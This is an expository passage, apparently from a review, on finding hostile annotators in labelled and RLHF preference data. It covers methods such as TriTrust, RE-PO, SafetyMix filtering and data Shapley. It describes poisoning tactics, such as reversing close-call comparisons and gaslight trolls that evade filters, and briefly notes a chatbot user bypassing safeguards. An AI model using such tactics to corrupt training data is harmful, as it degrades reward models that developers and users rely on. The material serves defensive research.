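Some newer methods use the items as well as the labels. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* explains, they train a neural network to predict the true label from the item while estimating a confusion matrix for each annotator. Multiplying the network's prediction by an annotator's matrix gives that annotator's expected answers. One such method, COINNet, also allows for occasional errors that depend on the item. On a set of photographs labelled by people, it reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for an earlier method that doesn't allow for such errors.

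COINNet was tested on ordinary human mistakes, with no planted saboteurs. It treats errors tied to particular items as rare outliers, so it might miss a group that consistently mislabelled one kind of item. It is also further from outcome-only detection than any agreement-based method, because it examines the items themselves.

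## Can hostile preferences be found, or even reversed, when training a reward model?

Annotators often compare an AI system's outputs instead of labelling them, picking the better of two chatbot answers or two clips of a simulated robot. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer or clip, including ones that nobody has compared. They then train the chatbot or robot to get high scores. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A saboteur who picks the worse answer therefore affects the final system through the reward model's scores.

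Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability of choosing one over the other:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(R_i − R_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −Σ log σ(R_chosen − R_rejected).

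This sum doesn't depend on who made each choice. Suppose honest annotators pick the better of two answers 88% of the time, and one annotator in four has exactly reversed preferences and picks it 12% of the time. The better answer then gets 69% of the choices, and the best-fitting score gap shrinks from 2 to 0.8. The better answer still scores higher, and would do so until half of the annotators were hostile.

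### Giving each annotator a signed trust

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add one number per annotator to the Bradley–Terry model. In their method, TriTrust, annotator k prefers clip i to clip j with probability

P = σ(α_k ΔR), where ΔR = R_i − R_j

α_k is annotator k's trust score. Like GLAD's expertise score, it can be positive, zero or negative. It is positive if the annotator tends to prefer the higher-scoring clip, negative if they tend to prefer the lower-scoring one, and zero if they tend towards neither. Unlike GLAD, which estimates labels for a fixed list of items, TriTrust learns a reward function that can also score new clips.

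TriTrust learns the trusts and the rewards together by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each number in the direction that improves the fit. The slope of the error with respect to an annotator's trust is

∂L/∂α_k = Σ [σ(α_k ΔR) − y] ΔR

where y is 1 if the annotator chose clip i and 0 if they chose clip j. A negative slope pushes trust up, and a positive slope pushes it down. The table shows the slope for one comparison in which the reward model currently scores clip i two points above clip j.

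| Annotator's choice | Slope when trust is 0 | Slope when trust is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clip i (higher score) | −1 | −0.54 |
| Clip j (lower score) | +1 | +1.46 |
| Average for a guesser | 0 | +0.46 |

An annotator's trust rises if they keep agreeing with the reward model and eventually becomes negative if they keep disagreeing. If the trust of an annotator who guesses drifts up to 0.5, it then falls back towards zero on average.

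These slopes measure each annotator against the current reward model, which the same annotators have shaped. As with yes-or-no labels, two opposite explanations fit the data equally well, because changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities the same. Choosing the wrong one means training a robot to do the opposite of what the honest annotators wanted.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the comparisons settle almost everything else if two conditions hold among annotators with nonzero trust:

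- Comparisons link every clip to every other, directly or through a chain.
- Shared comparisons link every annotator to every other in the same way. Two annotators are directly linked if both judged the same pair of clips and the two clips have different rewards.

Any two explanations that fit equally well are then related by R′ = aR + b and α′ = α/a, where a is not zero. The constant b does not affect any comparison. TriTrust fixes the size of a by scaling the trusts so that the largest in magnitude is 1 or −1, which leaves only the sign of a undecided.

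Hostile annotators are easier to identify when annotators' comparisons overlap. Suppose A has compared only clips x and y and prefers x, B has compared only y and z, and each clip can have any score. Whatever the truth about B, either A is honest and x is better, or A is hostile and y is better. B's choices are ambiguous in the same way, so there are four possible explanations. If A and B had both compared x and y, whether they agreed would rule out two of the four.

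The TriTrust tests do not meet the overlap condition, because each simulated annotator judged different pairs. The shared reward function is the only link between annotators. Training it on one annotator's clips changes the scores it gives to everyone else's. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover this case.

### The first vote decides the direction

TriTrust's starting point determines which of the two mirror-image explanations it learns. All rewards begin at zero and all trust values are equal, so the first training step works like a vote. If reliable annotators outnumber hostile ones, the reward model moves in the right direction and the trust values begin to separate, with each change reinforcing the other.

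Hosseini and colleagues tested this "stabilised" start on simulated preferences and compared it with a start from large random rewards. They ran each mixture 200 times and counted a run as correct if the learned rewards correlated above 0.5 with the true ones.

| Annotators | Correct with large random start | Correct with stabilised start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 36% | 100% |
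| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 62.5% | 0% |

With three reliable annotators and one hostile one, the stabilised start gave average trusts of about 0.84 for the reliable annotators and −0.84 for the hostile one, so the method was using the saboteur's choices in reverse. With three hostile annotators and one reliable one, it gave the reliable annotator negative trust. The trusts separated in both cases, so a clear separation does not show which annotators are reliable.

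When most annotators were reliable, the large random start was correct in less than half of runs. The paper attributes its failures to the arbitrary initial direction, but an arbitrary direction alone should give the right answer about half the time. More ordinary random starts, with initial gaps of up to about 0.5, were correct in at least 92% of runs with a reliable majority.

The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixes of reliable, guessing and hostile annotators in a group of ten. The stabilised method was right about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered hostile ones, close to chance when the two were equal, and wrong when hostile annotators outnumbered reliable ones. Guessers had little effect except near a tie. The "reliable majority" therefore only has to outnumber the hostile annotators, not make up more than half of the group.

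Every annotator in these tests supplied 256 comparisons, so counting people and counting choices gave the same result. In a real dataset, a saboteur who contributed far more comparisons than anyone else would presumably have more influence on the first vote.

### Saboteurs who reverse only some choices

A single trust value can hide part-time sabotage. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the constant saboteur with one who reversed a random half or quarter of their choices. The method still found the right direction in every run, but it no longer used the saboteur's choices in reverse. The saboteur's trust value was near zero when they reversed half their choices, and slightly above zero when they reversed a quarter.

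Both values make sense as averages. Someone who reverses half of their choices is indistinguishable from a guesser. Someone who reverses a quarter picks the better clip 69% of the time when the gap is 2, which looks like an honest but imprecise annotator. The reward model then keeps learning from all of this person's choices, including the reversed quarter. A saboteur could do more damage by choosing which comparisons to reverse, for example only those on one subject. TriTrust gives each annotator one trust value for all subjects, and its developers leave context-dependent trust to future work.

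### Results on control tasks

To test whether better rewards produce better behaviour, the researchers added TriTrust to PEBBLE, an earlier method that trains a simulated robot on comparisons and treats all annotators alike. Three annotators were reliable and the fourth always gave reversed preferences.

On Sweep-Into, a robot-arm task, TriTrust reached about 85% success, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. Plain PEBBLE stayed near zero. RIME, which screens out individual comparisons that look wrong, succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust. On a running task, TriTrust scored about 800 and the best competing method scored 570. The differences were smaller when the fourth annotator guessed instead of lying.

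An annotator who consistently lies can be more useful than one who guesses, as the calculations for yes-or-no labels suggested. In a walking task with two reliable annotators and two who guessed, the robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons when the fifth annotator was hostile and 263 when the fifth also guessed. The hostile annotator was more useful in three of the four pairs of annotator mixtures that differed in this way, though the advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

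Dawid and Skene's approach can also represent all three kinds of annotator, by estimating how often each one gives the answer that the reward model favours. On the walking task, a version of it built on the same reward network levelled off at about 850 and later fell to 700, while TriTrust stayed at about 950.

These results come from favourable conditions. RIME was designed for scattered bad comparisons, not for an annotator who is always hostile. The robot experiments also collected new comparisons during training, which is impossible with offline data. The earlier tests used simulated preferences that were fixed in advance, which is closer to what an analyst with an existing dataset would face.

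### Other ways to rate preferences

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply a related idea to language models. Their method gives each annotator a reliability η, the probability that a recorded choice is correct. If the language model currently gives the annotator's choice a probability p of being the better answer, the weight on that choice is

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

Suppose an annotator with a reliability of 0.8 picks an answer to which the model assigns a 10% chance of being better. The model then trains on the recorded choice with a weight of 0.08/0.26, or 31%, and on the opposite choice with a weight of 69%. The annotator's new reliability is the average weight of all their recorded choices.

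RE-PO requires a record of who made each choice, but it does not require several people to judge the same pair. Adding it to four existing training methods raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, by up to 7.0 percentage points. Cao and colleagues prove that it recovers annotators' true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model already predicts the true preferences perfectly, which is what a saboteur aims to prevent. The method also starts every annotator at a reliability of at least 0.5, so it initially treats no one as hostile.

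Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, need even less information about each comparison. They consider chatbot users who sometimes see two answers and click on the one they prefer. The company secretly generates the answers with two models, A and B, of which A is known to be better. If attentive users prefer A's answer in a share μ of cases, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

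1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks A 70% of the time and a careless one 50%. After 25 comparisons, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the two users' expected rates differ by about two standard errors. The calculation uses neither the questions nor the answers, which makes this method unusually close to outcome-only detection. But it requires a history for each user and a value for μ, which Cai and Li suggest estimating from a few dozen expert judgements.

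Attentiveness can only range from 0 to 1, so the method has no category for hostile users. It would rate someone who picked A 30% of the time as careless and discard their choices instead of reversing them. An honest user could get the same rating by asking mostly about subjects on which B is better. Cai and Li propose grouping users or taking their questions into account when this is a concern.

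Two other methods focus on the judgements, whereas TriTrust scores the people who made them. According to Hosseini and colleagues, RAPL (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2025) estimates how reliable each judgement is and weights it accordingly. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues) distinguishes pairs on which annotators disagree from pairs on which they are unanimous, which requires several people to have judged each pair.

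*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs neither annotator identities nor repeated judgements. It assumes that annotators apply different criteria, such as speed or smoothness, and trains four scoring components that it mixes based only on the clips. Two people who disagree about the same pair of clips therefore get the same mixture. The method also cannot identify a saboteur, because it does not rate annotators.

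| Method | Needs lasting identities | Needs several judgements of the same pair | Can reverse hostile choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriTrust | Yes | Only for its identifiability theorem | Yes |
| RE-PO | Yes | No | Yes |
| Users as Annotators | Yes | No, but needs two models of unequal strength | No |
| PrefMoE | No | No | No |

Knowing which rater gave each preference would help in finding hostile ones, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the preference datasets open to analysis do not reliably include rater identities.

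### Why accuracy can hide swapped choices

Without annotator identities, a developer can still check the finished reward model. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer annotators chose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well this measure reveals corruption by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of 160,800 training pairs. The results below are for DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters.

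| Choices swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Swaps detected by comparison with a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 64% of trials |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, fell much faster than accuracy. For DeBERTa, it halved when 16.3% of choices were swapped, and for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, it halved at 32.6%. A developer without a clean model for comparison would have little reason to be suspicious of a one- or two-point drop in accuracy.

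The Bradley–Terry model explains much of this difference. If the true score gap between two answers is 2, reversing 20% of choices at random cuts the best-fitting gap to about 1, but the better answer still has the higher score. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so in an ideal model it would not change until half of the choices were reversed.

A smaller gap matters in practice because other influences on the score become relatively stronger. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean data to 0.29 with 30% of choices swapped. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 questions, and scored the picks with the clean model. The benefit of this selection shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. Yet the corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising as the number of answers grew,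 so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

The damage also depends heavily on which choices are swapped. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins almost destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. A saboteur could therefore do the most harm by reversing close calls, on which honest annotators also disagree. This damage should at least lower accuracy on clean test pairs, but a saboteur who also contributed to the test pairs could obscure the drop.

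Wu's experiment used swaps made by the researcher, not choices from hostile annotators. It shows that a reward model can lose much of its signal without an obvious fall in accuracy, but not how often this happens. The statistical tests that do reveal swaps can show that a dataset differs from a clean one, but they don't identify whose choices are responsible.

### Hostile or merely different?

A method that rates annotators by agreement will also give low ratings to honest people with unusual views. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer blunt answers, 30 prefer gentle ones, and all their comparisons concern this choice. A reward model that counts everyone equally learns that a blunt answer has a 70% chance of being preferred. If the developer discards the 30, the model learns that everybody prefers blunt answers. If TriTrust gives the 30 negative trust, their choices count as further votes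 for bluntness. Hosseini and colleagues warn about this outcome and say reversal is appropriate only when annotators share an underlying goal.

Filtering annotators by consistency can skew the group that remains, although it seems fairer because it compares annotators with themselves and not with the majority. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined this approach with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to random groups of that person's ratings. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the less consistent half leaves a stricter group.

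The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Their appendix gives separate counts from simulated panels of five people. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels of only consistent annotators reached a different verdict on 17 requests, and panels of only inconsistent annotators did so on 11. The 18.6% may therefore combine changes in both directions.

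The measure also can't distinguish an honest annotator from a saboteur who inverts every rating, giving 90 instead of 10, because the inverted ratings vary by the same amount. An annotator who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme could also look inconsistent.

Honest people also contradict themselves more than one might expect. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators in PluriHarms fell along a continuous range, with no separate group of bad ones, and that neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted who would be inconsistent. Asking people to explain suspicious choices may not help much either. Wu showed 50 annotators an answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice the switch in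 91% of 200 trials, and many justified the choice.

The case for filtering is strongest when many choices are wrong. Yuan and colleagues compared a basic reward model with RIME's filter, using people's comparisons of simulated robots. On six movement tasks with 100 annotators, the average score was 67.3 with the filter and 60.7 without it. When the researchers reversed extra choices at random, performance also fell less with the filter than with most rival methods. On five robot-arm tasks with ten annotators, however, the averages were almost the same (62.5% and 62.7%). Yuan and colleagues suggest that few of those choices were wrong, so the filter was removing difficult but honest judgements.

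The case against filtering is strongest for questions of value, where there may be no correct answer. Even a large majority can share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction. They present this as a hypothesis, without results, but if they are right, the few unaffected annotators would look unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues favour checking annotators' consistency, but they say nobody yet knows whether filtering on it produces better reward models.

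A developer who cannot tell whether an outlier is hostile or sincerely disagrees can limit the damage by ignoring that person's choices instead of reversing them. Reversing a sincere dissenter's choices not only loses that person's views, as ignoring them would, but also adds weight to the opposite view. Questions with clear answers can help distinguish the two cases, since a sincere dissenter should get them right and a saboteur who always reverses their choices should get them wrong. But a saboteur who answers the clear questions honestly and reverses only the contested ones can leave exactly the same record as a sincere dissenter.

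## Should suspicion fall on single examples or on whole contributors?

Methods such as TriTrust rate each person as a whole, so they can miss a saboteur who reverses only some choices. A developer could instead judge each choice separately and discard only those that look wrong, but a single choice is weak evidence because an honest mistake looks the same as sabotage.

### Ten weak clues

Suppose a checking model disagrees with 80% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones. A developer who discarded every label it disagreed with would remove most of the wrong labels but also a fifth of the right ones.

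Pooling ten labels per person separates saboteurs from honest annotators much better than judging single labels. An honest annotator who labels everything correctly gets two disagreements on average, while a saboteur who reverses each label with 80% probability gets 6.8. Excluding everyone with five or more disagreements removes 94% of such saboteurs and 3% of honest annotators.

These figures assume that the model's mistakes about one person's labels are independent. An honest annotator who labeled only messages full of slang could have many disagreements with the model, and pooling them would strengthen a false accusation.

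Pooling also works less well when a contributor mixes good and bad work. Saboteurs who reverse one label in five get 3.2 disagreements on average, so the same rule catches only 19% of them. When it catches one, about seven of the ten labels it discards are correct.

### A controlled comparison

Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix to compare the two approaches. Each test uses 200 chat messages from simulated users, who supply about ten each and label them as safe or unsafe. Half the users are helpers, who label ordinary messages correctly, and the other half are trolls of one of six kinds. A small language model learns from these labels to recognise unsafe messages. The researchers measure its error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving the safe and unsafe classes equal weight.

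The filters look for cross-validated disagreement:

1. Split the training messages into several parts.
2. For each part, train a model on the other parts and use it to predict the labels in the part left out.
3. Flag every example where the prediction differs from the user's label.

Leaving a part out of training matters because a model could otherwise memorise a wrong label and then predict it. Example removal discards each flagged example. User removal discards everything from a user whose share of flagged examples exceeds a threshold. The combined method discards all data from the worst users, then removes the flagged examples of everyone else.

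| Users mixed with helpers | No filter | Examples removed | Users removed | Combination | All troll data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Troll: reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master troll: does the same with hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe troll: marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
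| Unsafe troll: marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy troll: often labels at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight troll: supplies only hard unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The last column shows what a filter could achieve if given the trolls' identities. "Hard" messages are ones people wrote to fool a classifier, for example by being offensive without using offensive words.

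Ju and colleagues conclude that user-based methods work best, but the table supports this only for the method that combines removing users with removing single examples. Against ordinary trolls, removing whole users did worse than removing examples, probably because even these trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly. The combined method caught 83% of the ordinary trolls' bad examples, compared with 68% for example removal. Nearly half of the data it discarded was good, so in this test the wrong labels must have done more harm than the loss of correct ones.

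A fourth filter, Soft PURR, discards individual low-scoring examples instead of banning users outright. An example's score is the average of how plausible its label looks and how plausible the same user's other labels look. The filter's error rate was 15% with ordinary trolls and 4% with helpers only, so it did no measurable harm when there were no trolls.

Small differences in the table mean little. The test set has only 100 unsafe messages, so misjudging one more of them adds half a percentage point to the error rate.

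### How gaslight trolls mislead the filter

With gaslight trolls, every one of these filters made the classifier worse than using no filter, probably because the checking models learn from the same data they check. Every hard unsafe message in the training set is labeled "safe", and the helpers supply only ordinary messages, so there are no correct labels to contradict the trolls. When the filter leaves out one troll's message, the model still learns from similar messages by other trolls, so it predicts "safe", which matches the false label.

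The same model may also predict "safe" for some of the helpers' unsafe messages, and the filter then discards their correct labels. This is especially damaging because only the helpers provide "unsafe" labels. Consistent with this, example removal found just 12% of the trolls' examples, and 71% of what it discarded was good data.

Ju and colleagues say the lack of correctly labelled hard messages is only part of the explanation, and it does not account for every result. In their figures, user removal discarded 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples and no good data, yet the error rate rose to 38%, which the paper does not explain.

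### What real chatbot users did

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to American adults on a public website in August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe how users could rate each reply thumbs up or thumbs down, and say they plan to filter the resulting data by user.

Ju and colleagues tested this idea on 527 user messages from 81 real conversations. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and the majority decided. A score that took account of the same user's other messages identified the poor ones better than a score based on each message alone. The scores came from an existing safety classifier trained on other data, so these users could not mislead it as the gaslight trolls did.

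This modestly supports pooling. The sample is small, "poor" covered off-topic and nonsensical messages as well as abuse, and the test was for bad messages rather than false feedback.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the same chatbot. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. By this measure, 26% were adversarial. Crowdworkers approved of 75% of users' messages in standard conversations and 46% in adversarial ones.

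The same users' feedback was more trustworthy than their messages:

| Chatbot replies that crowdworkers rated good | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a thumbs up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Replies without feedback | 84.8% | 76.6% |

Even in adversarial conversations, users tended to like the better replies. Someone can be hostile in one kind of contribution and honest in another, so a developer who discarded all feedback from abusive users would lose some useful judgements.

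Sincere feedback can also resemble sabotage. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real case in which a user responded positively after getting a chatbot to bypass its safeguards. A gaslight troll would give the same feedback, but this user may simply have been pleased.

Xu and colleagues also trained reward models on the thumbs ratings. Removing all feedback from users who often disagreed with a cross-validated model raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8%, even though there were far fewer labels (22,928) than thumbs ratings (94,428). Part of this advantage may come from the test, which also used annotators' labels. Adding the filtered thumbs ratings to the crowdworkers' labels raised accuracy only slightly, to 89.2%.

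### Fraud and careless work in paid data

Most documented misconduct in paid AI training work involves people earning money with less effort. Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (September 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do work meant to improve OpenAI's models. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), internal rules prohibited AI detectors and tools such as ChatGPT and Grammarly.

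An earlier case involved Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, describes a project for Google between March 2023 and April 2024 that was supposed to employ experts. Contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and text written by GPT models, and in many cases still got paid.

Scale AI also judged whole contributors. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets that listed workers by email address with labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks".

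Such lists treat each account as one person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which people with American or European accounts hire workers in other countries to do the tasks and split the wage. If several workers share an account, pooling averages their work, and a careful worker could be excluded for someone else's cheating. A worker with a bad record could presumably also start over by buying another account.

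Companies that collect robot demonstrations now face similar problems of scale. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the startup Memories.ai gathered over a million hours of first-person video from paid contributors in one month. An Nvidia engineering director told Shao that trustworthy labels are hard to produce when hands move subtly or objects are partly hidden.

Some of these companies judge recordings one at a time. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a data company that pays a base rate of 20 yuan per valid hour of video and rejects invalid footage. Contributors may also pay 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the camera, so they have a reason to record as much as possible. Neither article alleges fraud or sabotage in robot data.

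### Rating skill by situation

A middle option between banning a contributor and deleting single examples is to trust the contributor in some situations and not in others. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) developed such a method, ILEED, in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. It uses demonstrators' identities and actions but no outcome scores.

ILEED describes each situation s by a list of numbers f(s), showing which skills the situation requires, and each demonstrator i by a matching list ω_i, showing how good they are at each skill. Multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results gives the demonstrator's expertise in that situation:

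ρ_i(s) = σ(f(s) · ω_i)

The function σ, which also appears in the Bradley–Terry model, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a cook has skills of 1.5 at fetching and −1.5 at serving. In a situation that requires only fetching, with a weight of 2, the cook's expertise is σ(2 × 1.5) = σ(3), or about 0.95, and in one that requires only serving, with the same weight, it is σ(−3), or about 0.05.

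Expertise then determines how the demonstrator acts:

π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|

Here π* is the best policy, which gives the best action in each situation, and |A| is the number of possible actions. A demonstrator with an expertise of 1 follows the best policy, and one with an expertise of 0 picks actions at random. With six actions and an expertise of 0.7, a cook takes the best action 75% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time.

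Because π* is unknown, training adjusts the policy, the skills and the situation weights together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every expertise level is 1, this reduces to ordinary behaviour cloning.

### What ILEED achieved

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7% and a maximum of 60%. Most of these results provide little evidence about situation-dependent skill, because three of the four experiments gave each demonstrator a single expertise level for all situations. The researchers had found that distinguishing more situations did not help in those three.

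In a grid game with moving obstacles, one demonstrator in ten was competent and the others acted almost at random. ILEED scored 0.91 out of 1, and behaviour cloning scored 0.18. Filtering out the weak demonstrators cannot explain the whole gap, since cloning reached only 0.63 when all ten were competent. On a robot-arm task with recordings from six people, ILEED averaged a 66.4% success rate across seven mixtures of better and worse operators, while the strongest cloning method averaged 61.6%. Both methods reached 78% when they used all six people's data.

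A chess experiment tested ILEED's expertise estimates on players divided into five groups by rating. Without access to the ratings, ILEED ranked the groups correctly from their endgame moves, but the estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933, and the top two groups differed by 0.0001. Finding one weak player would be much harder than ranking large groups.

Only the last experiment rated skill by situation. Its three simulated demonstrators were each expert at one of three tasks and acted mostly at random in the other two. Excluding any of them would have removed the only expert at one task.

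| Chance of a good action outside own specialty | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

ILEED combined the three specialties well when each demonstrator's bad work was concentrated in particular tasks, but it did slightly worse than the best demonstrator when all of them were good at everything.

### What a saboteur does to the model

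In ILEED's model, the worst demonstrator acts at random. A saboteur like Dee, who always stands in front of the counter, is worse than random and entirely consistent. If three honest cooks always step aside in some situation and Dee always stands still, the best fit gives the honest cooks an expertise of 1 and Dee an expertise of 0 there. ILEED then ignores Dee's action, which is a good result, but it cannot use that action in reverse, as TriTrust could.

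If three saboteurs stand still and one honest cook steps aside, the best fit wrongly labels standing still as correct and the honest cook as incompetent. Situations that only a saboteur reaches are also dangerous, because no honest actions contradict the saboteur's. Consistent obstruction then looks like skill, unless the saboteur's low rating in similar situations carries over. The gaslight trolls benefited from the same kind of gap in the data.

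A model in which a contributor's expertise depends on the situation could expose a part-time saboteur who always misbehaves in the same circumstances. It would not isolate one who cooks well on Monday and blocks the counter on Tuesday in an identical kitchen, because it assigns the same expertise to both days.

### Allowing for organised bad behaviour

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) replaces ILEED's random actions with a second policy that can be bad in a consistent way. Its method, LEOS-IL, treats every demonstrator as mixing the same good policy and the same bad policy in different proportions. A model learns to predict who performed each recorded action. If Ana acts well 90% of the time and Dee 10%, and both supply equal amounts of data, then 90% of the good actions come from Ana. The method can therefore use these predictions to estimate how likely an action is to be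 good. It alternates between rating actions and rating people, so it evaluates examples and contributors together.

The recordings alone do not show which of the two policies is the good one, and the ratings sometimes come out inverted. Pan and colleagues resolved this by asking an expert to check five actions, and found that checking just one worked about as well. Yes-or-no labels can be inverted in the same way.

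The tests used six simulated demonstrators controlling virtual robots. When the demonstrators' share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, the first stage, which uses only offline data, classified over 99.9% of actions correctly in all four tasks. When only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were good, just 43% to 79% of the actions it labelled good were actually good. A second stage corrected most of these errors, but it requires the robot to practise in a simulator.

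The full method scored far higher than ILEED in every task, partly because of that practice. ILEED did about as well as plain behaviour cloning, beating it in five of eight comparisons. ILEED assumes that mistakes are random, which was not true here because the bad actions came from a half-trained robot.

LEOS-IL assumes that contributors differ in expertise. If its first estimates of expertise are nearly equal, it treats this as a failure and starts again, so it could keep searching for a weak contributor when all are equally good. It also assumes that all bad behaviour is of one kind. Two saboteurs with different tactics, or one saboteur among clumsy beginners, would violate that assumption, and Pan and colleagues tested neither case.

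## Can the trained model show whose data did harm?

In the SafetyMix tests, Ju and colleagues could remove every troll's data because they had created the trolls. An analyst who doesn't know who the saboteurs are can still remove one contributor's data at a time, retrain the model and see whether it improves.

### Leaving out one contributor

This procedure is called leave-one-out retraining. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, write the value of contributor i as

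V(D) − V(D without i)

where D is the whole training set and V is the performance, on separate test data, of a model trained on the set in brackets. A negative value means that the model does better without the contributor.

For 100 contributors, the analyst has to train at least 101 models. Detecting small effects takes many more, because two training runs on the same data rarely give the same result. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, finding a contributor whose data lowers accuracy by half a point takes about 32 runs with that person's data and 32 without.

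More runs do not help when saboteurs hide each other's effect. Suppose contributors A and B each supply a poisoned set of examples that teaches the model the same error:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honest data only | 90% |
| Honest data and A | 70% |
| Honest data and B | 70% |
| Honest data, A and B | 70% |

Leave-one-out starts from the last row, which includes both A's and B's sets. Removing A's set leaves B's, which still does all the damage, so accuracy stays at 70% and A's value is 0. B's value is 0 for the same reason. Leave-one-out can also miss the value of good data in this way. *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) points out that an example with an exact copy in the dataset gets no credit, because the copy remains when the example is removed.

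Leave-one-out can also assign too much blame. If accuracy stayed at 90% with either set alone and fell to 70% only with both, A and B would each get −20, a total of 40 points of blame for a 20-point loss.

### Averaging over many mixtures

Data Shapley, Ghorbani and Zou's alternative, applies the Shapley formula with contributors as the players and the model's performance as the team score. In the example, the honest data stays fixed, and A and B can join in either order. Whoever joins first lowers accuracy by 20 points, and the other changes nothing. Each joins first in one of the two orders, so each gets the average, −10.

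This reveals both saboteurs, but each one's share of the blame shrinks as their number grows. If ten contributors all taught the same error, each would get −2, which is harder to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

Unlike the analyst of the cooking log, an analyst who holds the training data can produce any missing result by training on the right mixture of contributors. The obstacle is cost, since 20 contributors already form more than a million mixtures. Ghorbani and Zou therefore use a sample:

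1. Put the contributors in a random order.
2. Add their data one contributor at a time, retraining after each addition and recording the change in performance.
3. Stop when performance is close to that of the model trained on everything, and count the remaining changes as zero.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each contributor's changes.

Step 3 saves time because extra data usually matter less as the training set grows, but sabotage can undermine this shortcut. In the example, a model trained on a little honest data might reach 70% on its way to 90%. The procedure would then stop and assign no blame in that round to a poisoned set later in the order.

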